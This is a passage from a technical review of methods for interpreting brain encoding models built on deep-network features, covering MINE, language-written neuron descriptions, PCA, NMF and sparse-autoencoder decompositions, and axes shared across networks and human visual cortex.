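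aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here kᵢ is a transformed version of the token and d is a scaling constant. The weights add up to one, and a token that matches the query well gets a large weight. The model does this 128 times in parallel with different parts of the query, then turns the weighted averages into a predicted response. This readout is more flexible than a weighted sum, so a good score is less clearly due to the features. When Grosbard and colleagues replaced LLaVA's features, accuracy relative to the noise ceiling fell only from 0.54 to 0.49 with CLIP and 0.47 with DINOv2, a network trained on images alone.

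To find the tokens that matter in a given photograph, MINE uses integrated gradients. It compares the photograph with a neutral input in which every token is x̄, an average token from many pictures. The contribution of token i is

cᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢr̂(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from neutral to the full photograph, and ∇ᵢr̂ measures how strongly the prediction depends on token i at each value of α. The tokens' contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the full photograph and the neutral input. Grosbard and colleagues approximated the integral in ten steps and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

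MINE then finds the ten words in LLaVA's vocabulary that best match each of these tokens, which gives 500 words, many of them repeated. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, condenses the list into a short description of what drives the voxel in that photograph.

### How well the descriptions hold up

Grosbard and colleagues tested each stage. Replacing the top 50 tokens with average ones reduced the explained variance by 27.4%, more than replacing 50 random tokens did, so the model relies on them. But keeping only the top tokens and replacing the rest gave worse predictions than keeping the same number of random tokens. They suggest that a random selection gives a rough overview of the whole scene. If so, a voxel's predicted response depends on more than the part of the photograph that MINE identifies.

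They also used an image generator to make new pictures from the descriptions. The model's predictions for these pictures were closer to the measured responses to the original photographs than its predictions for pictures based on random or low-scoring tokens.

The main test was to edit photographs. If x is a photograph that drives the voxel, x′ one that doesn't, and f the feature that MINE has named in x, then

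faithfulness = [r̂(x′ with f added) − r̂(x′)] / [r̂(x) − r̂(x′)]

A score of 1 means that adding the feature raises the predicted response to that of x, and 0 means it has no effect. Features from the top tokens scored higher than features from random ones. Removing the named feature from a photograph that drove the voxel also lowered the predicted response. Grosbard and colleagues scored all these edits with the fitted model and did not scan people viewing the edited images. They state that their analysis is causal for the model but only correlational for the brain.

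Finally, they combined the descriptions from many photographs into profiles of 225 voxels, less than 0.3% of the total. In the FFA, one profile lists glasses, hats and hairstyles, and another lists close-up faces of horses, dogs and cats. In the PPA, one voxel's profile combines snowy landscapes with kitchen and bathroom fixtures. Edits based on a profile raised the predicted response more than edits based on a single photograph. However, they built each profile from the quarter of that voxel's edits with the highest faithfulness and reused the same photographs to test it, so this selection may explain some of the improvement.

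### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad and colleagues described 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 in words, working from whole images instead of image parts. A fitted model of each neuron ranked 1.2 million photographs, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each of the top 15 and bottom 15. Gemini then used only the captions to write one description of what excites the neuron and, for neurons that images can also suppress, another of what suppresses it.

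An image generator turned each description into new pictures. Because exact positions and angles are hard to specify in words, Lad and colleagues shifted, rotated and resized the pictures to get the most extreme prediction. They did the same with random photographs for comparison. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the best picture reached the top or bottom 5% of predicted responses to natural images.

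| Lad and colleagues | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The V1 descriptions mention edges, orientations and stripe widths, although the researchers gave the system no information about V1. This is a useful check, because decades of recordings have shown that V1 neurons respond to such features. The V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture. One neuron's description, for example, was of a glossy, eye-like form.

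As with MINE, the fitted model scored the new pictures, which were not shown to monkeys. Random photographs are also a weak comparison, because images that strongly drive one neuron in these recordings tend to drive many others in the same area. A description of a different neuron might have done well too. Testing each neuron with pictures made for its neighbours would show how specific the descriptions are.

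### When the images or the language model supply the pattern

A fluent description can reflect the photographs or the language model more than the voxel. Winter sports appear in MINE's profiles for face, body, place and word areas, but these areas are unlikely to all be selective for skiing. The NSD photographs come from a collection with many pictures of sport, and a picture of a skier contains a whole body, bright clothing and an open landscape. Voxels with different preferences could therefore get similar descriptions.

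Grosbard and colleagues saw something similar in a test with a known answer. They trained the same kind of model to recognise object categories and used MINE to describe the artificial neurons that signalled each one. MINE identified all eight categories correctly, but it described the aeroplane neuron as detecting aircraft on runways with cargo equipment nearby. The training label was only "airplane", and the runways and equipment came from the photographs of aeroplanes.

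The profiles of the word areas are the most puzzling, because researchers define these areas by their stronger response to written words, yet the profiles describe people, clothing, animals and sport. Overlap between regions may partly explain this. All five voxels listed for the first part of the visual word form area have the same numbers as voxels listed for the FFA, with similar descriptions. Two voxels from the second part appear in no face or body list, and their profiles mention trains, clock towers and computer monitors. These objects often have letters or numbers on them, so the voxels may respond to writing that the method did not identify.

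The vocabulary can also hide a voxel's preference. Grosbard and colleagues note that LLaVA's training favours the words people use in questions about pictures, such as "person" over "torso" or "neck". A voxel that responds to necks could therefore get a profile about people. Summarising the words with another language model makes the profile easier to read but cannot restore the missing detail.

Lad and colleagues face a related problem, because most of their system depends on similar images. They ranked photographs from ImageNet, and the models that captioned images, generated pictures and predicted V4 responses were all trained on ImageNet or data that overlap with it. A feature common in such data is easy to caption, draw and model, so the stages can produce consistent results that are wrong about the neuron. Shared bias cannot explain the whole result, because the random photographs passed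 through the same fitted model and did much worse. Lad and colleagues say that tests with other kinds of image, such as art or scientific pictures, would show how far the descriptions generalise.

An image generator can also bias the images a search produces. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes an experiment that exposes this bias by running one search with BigGAN and another with DeePSim. A monkey neuron's measured firing rate guided both searches directly, without a fitted model, and the monkey saw the two sets of images in random order. Features that appear in the results of both searches are less likely to be artifacts of either generator.

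MINE has yet to be tested by scanning people while they look at the original and edited photographs. Such a test could work despite the noise in the measurements. If a voxel's noise ceiling is 0.4 for the average of three viewings, the noise variance of one viewing is 4.5 times the signal variance. The noise in the difference between two single viewings then has a standard deviation three times the signal's. Averaging over 36 pairs of photographs reduces this to half the signal's standard deviation, so a typical scanning session could detect an edit that changes the response by one signal standard deviation on average.

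## Condensing fitted models into a few axes

Describing voxels one at a time takes a lot of work, and the descriptions can overlap, as some of Grosbard and colleagues' profiles did. If many voxels respond to different mixtures of the same few things, researchers could describe those things once and then record how strongly each voxel responds to them.

### One matrix for all voxels

To look for shared patterns, researchers stack the weight vectors of all voxels into a matrix W, with one row per voxel and one column per feature. They then search for a few axes, a₁ to a_k, from which they can rebuild every row. For one voxel,

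w ≈ c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_k a_k

All voxels share the axes, and only the coordinates c₁ to c_k differ from voxel to voxel. Putting this into the encoding model gives

predicted response ≈ c₁(a₁·f(x)) + … + c_k(a_k·f(x)) + b

Each axis therefore acts as one new feature, and k coordinates replace thousands of weights.

Suppose four voxels have the weights (3, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1) on three features. The first two voxels lie along the axis (1, 1, 0)/√2, with coordinates 3√2 and 2√2. The other two lie along (0, 0, 1), with coordinates 2 and 1. Two axes are therefore enough to reproduce all four voxels' weights exactly. The squared weights add up to 18 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 31, of which the first axis accounts for 26, or 84%, and the second for 5, or 16%.

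For larger matrices, principal component analysis (PCA) finds such axes. It chooses perpendicular axes one after another, each capturing as much of the remaining squared weight as possible. These axes are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the directions that this matrix scales without turning. In the example, WᵀW has the rows (13, 13, 0), (13, 13, 0) and (0, 0, 5). It scales the two axes by factors of 26 and 5, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, by 0.

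Keeping only the first axis would preserve 84% of the squared weight, but for each of the last two voxels, the model would then predict the same response to every image, so a model can fail completely in some voxels even when the overall share is high. PCA usually starts by subtracting the average weight vector from every row. In the example, this turns the leading axis into a contrast between the first two features and the third, and raises its share to 96%.

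The weights alone do not determine the axes. The pair (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) would reproduce the four voxels' weights just as well, because it spans the same plane. Every method needs an extra rule to choose among such pairs, and the rule affects what the axes seem to mean.

### Semantic axes from films

Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012), in *A Continuous Semantic Space*, applied PCA to the weights that their fitted models gave to category labels. Five people, three of them authors, watched two hours of films in the scanner. An observer labelled the objects and actions in every second of film, and WordNet supplied the broader categories, so a clip with a wolf also counted as showing a carnivore and a mammal. This gave 1,705 categories. The analysis was done separately for each person, using the roughly 8,000 to 12,000 voxels from across the cortex that the model predicted better than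 chance.

The resulting axes could have come from the films instead of the brain. Cars usually appear with roads, for example, and a penalty on large weights makes the weights follow such correlations, as in the earlier example with two features. PCA of the weights could therefore return the main axes of the films even if the brain had no preferred axes.

Huth and colleagues therefore also ran PCA on the film labels to test whether the weights merely reflected the films. If they did, the films' axes would explain the weights as well as the axes computed from the weights. In each person, between six and eight of the axes computed from that person's weights explained significantly more than the films' axes did.

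To test whether people share axes, the study computed a set of axes for each of the five people from the other four people's weights. In four of the five, the first four shared axes explained more of the variance in the person's weights than the first four film axes did. On average across the five people, the shared axes explained 19% of this variance, compared with 10% for the film axes and about 26% for the first four axes computed from the person's own weights.

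Because the features have names, the axes are fairly easy to interpret. The first separates things that move, such as people and vehicles, from things that stay still. The second separates people and communication from everything else, the third separates civilisation from nature, and the fourth separates living from non-living things. None of the four matches the distinction between places and other things, even though several brain areas respond selectively to places. Huth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a stronger role for places because they used still images.

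The shared axes also formed a smooth map on the cortex. Neighbouring voxels had more similar coordinates on these axes than on any of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of four axes. PCA did not use the voxels' locations, so the smoothness is separate evidence that the axes reflect the brain.

However, four axes are not enough to match the full model. Huth and colleagues used the full model to identify which stretch of a new film a person was watching, and were right 76% of the time, compared with 1.9% by chance. They were right 49% of the time with the four shared axes and 74% of the time with 64 or more. The additional axes improve the predictions, but these data cannot distinguish them from the axes of the films.

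### Applying the method to network features

The same steps work with network features. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the weights this way before dividing the body area in two. An axis in a network's feature space has no category names, so researchers interpret it by ranking photographs by their position on it, a·f(x), and looking at those at both ends.

Rotating the feature space changes the individual weights but not this ranking, because the axis rotates with the features. Rescaling individual features can still change the axes.

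A large share of squared weight also does not guarantee a large share of the predicted response, because a large weight on a feature that hardly varies has little effect. Running PCA on the predicted responses avoids this problem. In either case, the equivalent of the films' axes is the principal components of the network's features for the same photographs. If an axis isn't compared with these components, it may reflect the network and the photographs more than the brain.

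### Two network axes and monkey IT

Researchers can also take the axes from the network first and then place neurons on them. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) passed 1,224 images (51 objects, each from 24 angles) through AlexNet and applied PCA to the responses of its first fully connected layer. Fifty components captured 85% of the variance in that layer. The two leading axes run roughly from stubby to spiky objects and from animate to inanimate objects.

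A model fitted to recordings from single neurons in macaque IT predicted each neuron's response as a weighted sum of an image's 50 coordinates. The weights define the neuron's preferred axis. Firing rose steadily along this axis and changed little along perpendicular ones. For 29 neurons, the model explained an average of 49% of the response variance, when the most any model could explain was 56%.

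When Bao and colleagues plotted the neurons by the first two coordinates of their preferred axes, the neurons fell into four groups, which matched four networks of areas in IT. Neurons in the body areas prefer spiky animate objects, and those in the face areas prefer stubby animate ones. The other two networks, both newly discovered, prefer spiky and stubby inanimate objects. Bao and colleagues found the spiky inanimate network by electrically stimulating a site and using fMRI to see which areas responded. No known network matched the stubby inanimate quadrant, so they searched for one with fMRI and found it. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Bao knew of no earlier case of a deep network correctly predicting a previously unknown feature of the brain. The whole map repeats at three stages of IT, with later stages less sensitive to viewing angle.

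Silhouettes and invented objects from the four quadrants produced a similar arrangement in fMRI, so the map does not depend on recognising familiar objects. But the map is coarse. After removing the first two of the 50 coordinates, Bao and colleagues found no further grouping of neurons with similar preferences.

*High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports the same four networks in two more monkeys, but these networks do not account for the cortex between the stripes of areas that respond to animate things. The study instead maps IT with 25 axes.

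### Testing the map in people

In people, the evidence is better for an effect of spikiness than for the map as a whole. Coggan and Tong (2023), in *Spikiness and animacy as potential organizing principles of human ventral visual cortex*, consider spikiness a promising principle, partly because it revealed subdivisions within scene-selective cortex. According to Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, Coggan and Tong's fMRI study found human brain regions that responded preferentially to each of the four quadrants. However, these regions largely coincided with the known face, body and other category areas, and the map did not clearly repeat along the ventral stream.

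Both the monkey study and this human one have a confound, because faces are stubby and most of the bodies they used are spiky. A region that prefers faces would therefore seem to prefer stubby animate objects. As Kidder and colleagues describe, Yargholi and Op de Beeck separated the two with 52 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and manufactured objects, with equal numbers of stubby and spiky examples in each category. For an outline with perimeter P and area A, they defined the aspect ratio as

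P² / (4πA)

Aspect ratio, as measured here, is 1 for a circle, 1.3 for a square and 3.9 for a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide. Object-selective areas in the human brain distinguished strongly between categories and between animate and inanimate things, but only weakly between stubby and spiky ones. V1 carried more information about aspect ratio.

Kidder and colleagues suspected that fMRI was too slow to detect a brief shape signal, so they showed the same pictures to 20 people while recording EEG. Aspect ratio affected the EEG signal, but earlier, more briefly and more weakly than animacy and category. When they replaced the pictures with silhouettes, aspect ratio had the strongest effect of the three. The leading axis can therefore depend on which pictures people see, but because EEG does not locate signals precisely, the result provides little evidence about a map in the human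 equivalent of IT.

Other studies find human brain areas that respond to spikiness itself. A conference abstract, *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices*, reports three areas that prefer spiky objects, whether or not they are animate, and none that prefers stubby ones. Another abstract, *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex* (Hu, Chun and Xu, 2026), describes separate regions for spikiness and for animacy. These results suggest that both properties influence the human visual cortex, but finding separate regions for each does not show that four networks combine them.

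The names of the axes are also uncertain. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, mapped 15 properties of objects, including animacy, real-world size, heaviness and naturalness, using three people's brain responses to 8,640 images. All 15 produced smoother maps than shuffled ratings did, and no property was clearly dominant. Many of the properties correlate with each other, so a smooth map of animacy might equally be a map of agency or the ability to move. A smooth map is therefore weak evidence for the name a researcher gives an axis.

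### Forbidding negative values

PCA can describe a voxel as one pattern minus another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in the axes and the coordinates to be zero or more, so it can only describe a voxel by adding patterns together.

Suppose three voxels respond to faces and food with strengths (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). PCA without centring returns "faces plus food", with 55% of the squared response, and "faces minus food", with 45%. Neither axis alone describes the voxel that responds only to faces. NMF cannot subtract one axis from another, so describing the first voxel requires an axis with no food, and describing the second requires one with no faces. The two axes must therefore be "faces" and "food", and the third voxel is a mixture of both.

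This works because some voxels have only one preference. If the voxels were (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), many pairs of non-negative axes would rebuild them exactly. NMF also cannot represent a pattern that suppresses a voxel's response, although images suppress many neurons in monkeys.

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers switched from PCA to NMF to get components that were easier to interpret. One of its examples is work by Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), who decomposed voxel responses directly instead of the weights of a fitted model. Without specifying in advance which categories to look for, they found a component that was highly selective for food.

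Comparing whole voxels could easily miss such a response. If neurons that respond to food share voxels with neurons that respond to other things, individual voxels may not look selective for food. A decomposition can still separate the two responses if their proportions vary across voxels. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, which uses NSD, provides further evidence for a food response.

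Forbidding negative values does not always change the axes. Huth and colleagues also tried NMF on their film data, as well as independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. Both gave results qualitatively similar to PCA's.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can have more axes than inputs, but it uses only a few of them for any one image. It is a small network with two steps. If v is a list of numbers to describe, such as the responses of a brain area or a network layer, the encoder turns it into activations z, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of v:

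z = max(0, Ev + b)

v ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one item in a dictionary, and z specifies how much of each item to use. Training adjusts E, b and D to make this quantity small:

‖v − Dz‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activation so that most items stay at zero, and α sets the balance between them.

This penalty helps to fix the axes. Suppose an image activates one item with a strength of 1. If we rotated the axes by 45 degrees, describing the same image would take two coordinates of about 0.71, which add up to about 1.41, so the penalty is lower with the original axes. A penalty on squares, as in ridge regression, would be 1 in both cases and so would not help to fix the axes.

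Wasserman and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on fMRI responses from NSD, with a separate dictionary for each person and brain region. Each dictionary item is a pattern of activity across the region's voxels. They supplemented the roughly 10,000 measured responses per person with about 120,000 that an encoding model predicted for other photographs. Language models proposed about 1,300 concepts from captions of the photographs that activated the items most, and another model checked which photographs showed each concept. An item's score for a concept depends on how many of the item's top photographs show that concept, with an adjustment for rare concepts.

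The table gives the average number of concepts for which a method found at least one component scoring above 0.5.

| Method in Wasserman and colleagues | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

PCA and NMF matched fewer concepts than single voxels did. The sparse autoencoders matched the most, but they also had more chances to match a concept, with about 9,000 distinct components above the threshold compared with 226 for ICA. ICA matched almost as many concepts as the autoencoders once it was given the predicted responses.

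Those predicted responses, which come from a model, contribute a lot. In a further test, Wasserman and colleagues trained all the methods on the combined data but ranked only photographs with measured responses. A single ICA run then matched 10.4% of the concepts, and a single sparse autoencoder matched 5.6%. The sparse autoencoder's lead therefore depends on how they count matches.

In the extrastriate body area (EBA), the components include surfing, tennis, frisbee and tooth brushing, and in the parahippocampal place area (PPA), they include stone architecture. These distinctions are finer than those reported in earlier studies. But the photographs come from the same collection that led to winter sports appearing in so many of Grosbard and colleagues' profiles, and a component for "surfing" might respond to a body against open water. Wasserman and colleagues say that targeted experiments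 are needed to confirm the new components.

### Matching network dictionaries to voxels

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of six vision networks instead of on brain responses. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 16 times as many items as the layer had outputs. For each voxel in NSD, they looked for the single item whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's response.

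The average voxel's best match across all networks and layers had a similarity of 0.24, and the highest in the dataset was 0.76. An encoding model with fitted weights averaged 0.34, so a single item per voxel reached about 72% of the fitted model's score. Picking the best item from a large dictionary inflates the score only slightly. With 9,000 photographs, the best of 12,000 unrelated items would reach a similarity of about 0.04 by chance.

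However, Mao and colleagues matched the items before setting negative activations to zero, so the values they compared with the voxels were not sparse. The matched items also agreed only partly with the fitted weights. When the researchers tested whether the same pairs of voxels were similar in both, the correlation was just 0.19 for the vision transformer version of CLIP, which had the highest average similarity to the voxels. A single item that follows a voxel's response fairly well may therefore leave out much of what the fitted model uses.

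Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, built the dictionary into the encoding model. They started from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, and divided each photograph into an 8 × 8 grid. A further network describes each square as a mixture of visual patterns called prototypes, from a dictionary of 1,000. It measures the similarity s_p between the square and each prototype, keeps the 128 highest, and gives prototype p the weight

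exp(s_p) / Σⱼ exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over those 128. The weights are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the prototypes so that the network can predict the DINOv3 features of the next square from those of the squares before it. No labels or brain data enter at this stage. Chen and colleagues then average the prototype weights over the grid, giving some positions more influence than others, and fit a linear model from the 1,000 averages to each voxel.

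Across eight areas, this model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.394 with the responses of the eight people in NSD, compared with 0.338 for a linear model on the DINOv3 features. A more flexible, nonlinear model reached about 0.45, and the noise ceiling was 0.57. The gain over the linear model may not come from the prototypes, because this model also has extra trained layers that combine information across the photograph.

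The prototypes with the largest weights mostly fit what researchers know about each area. They show faces for the occipital face area (OFA) and sports scenes for the EBA. Principal components of the same DINOv3 features had no clear themes, and the top items of a standard sparse autoencoder mixed faces with text in the OFA. Chen and colleagues made these comparisons by eye. Surprisingly, many of the top prototypes for the visual word form area show food. Chen and colleagues suggest that food photographs share fine, repetitive textures with writing. Alternatively, neurons that respond to food may share voxels with neurons that respond to words.

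### Accuracy and recurrence

A model with 1,000 prototypes is still hard to understand, so it is useful to know how well a few of them predict a voxel's response. Chen and colleagues refitted the model for one person using only the prototypes with the largest weights. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured responses in the second part of the fusiform face area (FFA-2), in the EBA and PPA, and on average.

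| Prototypes in Chen and colleagues | FFA-2 | EBA | PPA | Average of 12 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 0.358 | 0.295 | 0.126 | 0.214 |
| Top 16 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 0.206 | 0.272 |
| Top 64 | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.327 | 0.329 |
| All 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.424 | 0.416 |

Four prototypes reach 69% of the full model's correlation in the face area but only 30% in the place area. A short list of top prototypes therefore summarizes some areas fairly well but others poorly. BrainExplore's concept counts don't measure how much accuracy its components keep, because a component can be easy to name and still explain little of a region's response.

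An axis that reflects how the visual cortex works should also appear in more than one person. Chen and colleagues found that people shared many of an area's top ten prototypes, especially in face and body areas. But everyone's model used the same dictionary, so the overlap shows that people's voxels favour the same prototypes, not that each brain would yield them independently.

Wasserman and colleagues provide a stricter test, because they learned each person's dictionary separately and then compared the lists of concepts found in each region. For two people, the share of concepts on either list that appeared on both ranged from 67% in the retrosplenial cortex to 84% in the EBA. Lists from randomly chosen regions also overlapped a lot, and only the EBA and the occipital place area showed significantly more overlap than those. For all eight people together, overlap was above chance in six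 of the nine regions. However, these comparisons use only the concepts' names, and two people's components can share a name without responding to the same photographs.

Changing the images can also change what an axis appears to represent. When Bao and colleagues rebuilt their axes from another 1,593 images, the second axis ran from curved to straight-edged shapes and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. The images at its extremes were broadly similar to the earlier ones, so the axis may have stayed much the same even though a different description now fit it best.

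PCA gives the same axes each time, apart from their signs, unless two axes carry equal variance, but ICA and sparse autoencoders start from random numbers and can end up with different components. Wasserman and colleagues found that adding a second run raised the share of matched concepts by only 0.2 percentage points for ICA and 0.7 for the sparse autoencoder. A second run therefore adds few concepts, but it may still divide the same concepts among different components. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy varied by only about 0.01 when they changed the number of prototypes, but this does not show that a second dictionary would contain the same prototypes.

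An axis that persists through all these changes may still be specific to the network that supplied the features, so Bao and colleagues also computed the two leading axes from eight other networks and compared them with AlexNet's.

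## How many axes networks and brains share

Bao and colleagues compared only the two leading axes of each network. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, extended the comparison to more than 200,000 axes and to the human visual cortex. They found that the brain shares the same axes that recur across networks, and that keeping fewer than ten of these axes per network preserves its RSA match to the brain. In a different analysis of the same scans, however, responses were reliable along thousands of axes. These results conflict less than they seem to, because RSA gives very little weight to axes with low variance.

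### Axes that recur across networks

Chen and Bonner passed 72,128 photographs through each network and kept only the highest value in each feature map, which discards information about position. They then applied PCA to every layer and treated each principal component as one axis. They scored the axes using 872 other photographs that all eight people in NSD had seen.

An axis's universality measures how well other networks predict it. Chen and Bonner used ridge regression to predict the photographs' positions on the axis from all the layers of another network, and correlated the predictions with the actual positions on held-out photographs. If r_dm is this correlation for axis d and network m, and there are M other networks, then

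universality of axis d = median(r_d1, r_d2, …, r_dM)

For brain similarity, they made the same prediction from one person's voxel responses and averaged the correlations, q_d1 to q_d8, over the eight people:

brain similarity of axis d = (q_d1 + q_d2 + … + q_d8) / 8

Both scores are near 1 for an axis that every other network or person predicts well, and near 0 for one that they cannot predict. The regression predicts the network from the brain, which is the reverse of an encoding model. A high brain similarity therefore means that voxel responses contain the information on that axis, but the axis may explain little of those responses.

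Most axes scored near zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Very few matched the brain without recurring across networks. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores in four sets of networks. The last column controls for each axis's rank by variance, because the highest-variance components of different networks tend to be alike.

| Set of networks | Axes | Correlation | With order of variance controlled |
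|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of ResNet-18, trained from different random weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 copies of ResNet-50, trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The order of variance thus accounts for much of the relationship, but not all of it. The untrained networks had the highest correlation, yet even their most universal axes matched the brain much less closely than those of trained networks. Random filters respond similarly to obvious properties of photographs, such as broad gradients of brightness, so untrained networks also share axes, but training adds shared axes that match the brain better.

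Some of these learned axes are related to meaning. Chen and Bonner used RSA to compare features of the photographs' captions with the 100 most universal axes from the last layer before the output in the networks trained on different tasks. The correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal axes from the same layer and 0.05 for the most universal axes of untrained networks.

They also measured how much a network's RSA match to the brain depends on its universal axes. They chose each network's best layer on half of the 872 photographs and tested it on the other half. When they kept only the ten most universal axes, or only the top five, the match stayed about the same, and it rose slightly in all three sets of trained networks.

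Universality depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that in a set of networks trained to count red pixels, the count would be universal but have little relevance to the brain. The networks within each of their main sets had also learned from the same images. In a preliminary test, four networks trained on different kinds of photographs, including one trained on faces, still shared some axes, and these shared axes again matched the brain best.

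The number of photographs also limits the study, since five-fold cross-validation leaves about 700 to train each regression. An axis that takes more photographs to predict will score low on both measures, even if every network and every brain has it. The study therefore probably overestimates how many axes are unique to one network, and such axes may account for part of the correlation between the two measures. The pattern does not depend on ridge regression, however. Chen and Bonner found much the same variation in scores when they predicted each axis from the single best-matching unit or voxel.

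### Dimensions that people can interpret

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, looked for shared dimensions without using principal components. They showed 162 networks 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds. For each network, they computed a table S of how similar the last layer before the output was for every pair of photographs, then approximated it as

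S ≈ WWᵀ

W is a matrix with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative values. Each column is a dimension, defined by the photographs with the largest values in it. This method is a form of the non-negative factorisation that other researchers have applied to voxels, and it produced 8,100 dimensions in all.

Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of one network one to one with the 50 of another, choosing the pairs that maximised total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance. This is a stricter test than regression, which can assemble an axis from pieces of many others. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated factorisations of the same network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur only in part.

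Online raters then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found nothing in common for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or idea, with or without a similar appearance. A dimension that researchers cannot interpret may therefore be peculiar to one network.

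Removing one of these universal dimensions harmed the reconstruction of a network's similarity table about as much as removing a network-specific one. Within a network, the typical correlation between a dimension's universality and the harm caused by removing it was only 0.08. In Chen and Bonner's results, by contrast, universal axes tended to have high variance. The difference suggests that variance alone does not make a dimension universal.

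Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting recordings from IT in two macaques (r = 0.74) and human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76). But networks differ in many ways besides universality. The set includes 25 copies of ResNet-50 that each learned one visual task, such as removing noise from an image, and these scored low on universality. If they are poor brain models for some other reason, they could raise the correlation.

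A comparison within each network avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues split every network's dimensions at the median universality score, and the more universal half predicted the monkey recordings better. It also predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The advantage is consistent but modest, and the less universal half still contains some information about human judgements.

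No single design choice explained universality. Architecture, number of parameters, ImageNet accuracy and training set size had no significant effect, although training on tasks involving objects and scenes produced more universal dimensions than training on tasks such as removing noise. When researchers trained nine networks further to match human similarity judgements, universality rose in eight of them.

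### Reliable variance along thousands of axes

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) measured how many axes of the brain's response carry a reliable signal. Ordinary PCA cannot answer this because it counts noise as variance, so they compared responses to two viewings of the same photographs in NSD.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the tables of responses on the first and second viewing, with one row per photograph and one column per voxel. On seven-eighths of the photographs, Gauthaman and colleagues found the pair of directions u₁ and v₁ along which the two viewings varied together most, then the next pair, and so on. On the remaining photographs, they computed the reliable variance of axis k:

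V_k = covariance of X₁u_k and X₂v_k

Noise differs between viewings, so V_k averages zero for an axis that carries no reliable signal about new photographs. At high k, a single V_k is too noisy to use, so the researchers averaged V_k over groups of neighbouring axes, using wider groups as k increased.

The reliable variance fell steadily from the first axis to nearly the ten-thousandth, following a power law:

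V_k ∝ k^(−1.6)

In a power law, every tenfold increase in k reduces the variance by the same factor, here about 40. The signal has no cutoff beyond which only noise remains, so the number of axes a study detects depends on how much data it has. The pattern was the same in all eight people and in V1, V2, V3 and V4 separately.

People also share many of these axes. Gauthaman and colleagues used 766 photographs that every participant had seen at least twice. They rotated one person's responses to line up with another's, then tested the alignment on held-out photographs. They found shared variance along more than 100 axes, and the number of photographs limited how many they could detect. When they instead matched voxels by anatomical location, they detected only about ten. The other shared axes are laid out differently across each person's cortex, so a map averaged over people will miss them.

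Because the method averages over groups, it does not show what any single axis in the long tail represents. A frontal region outside the visual cortex had a similarly shaped spectrum, though about ten times weaker, so the shape is not specific to vision.

A few underlying variables can produce responses that span many perpendicular axes. If a spot moves along a line and different voxels respond at each position, only the spot's position changes, but PCA needs many axes to describe the responses. Gauthaman and colleagues accept that a nonlinear method might find a simpler description.

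The power law does not hold everywhere. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, fitted one to separate areas in NSD, using a different estimate of reliable variance. Most ventral areas fitted well, with variance falling roughly as 1/k. The exceptions included the presubiculum, the prostriate area and the higher temporal areas TE1 and TE2. But these areas were not low-dimensional. Ghosh and colleagues measured effective rank,

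effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

where p_k is the share of the variance on axis k. If m axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is m. It tended to be higher in higher areas, which suggests a broad range of useful axes followed by a sharper drop.

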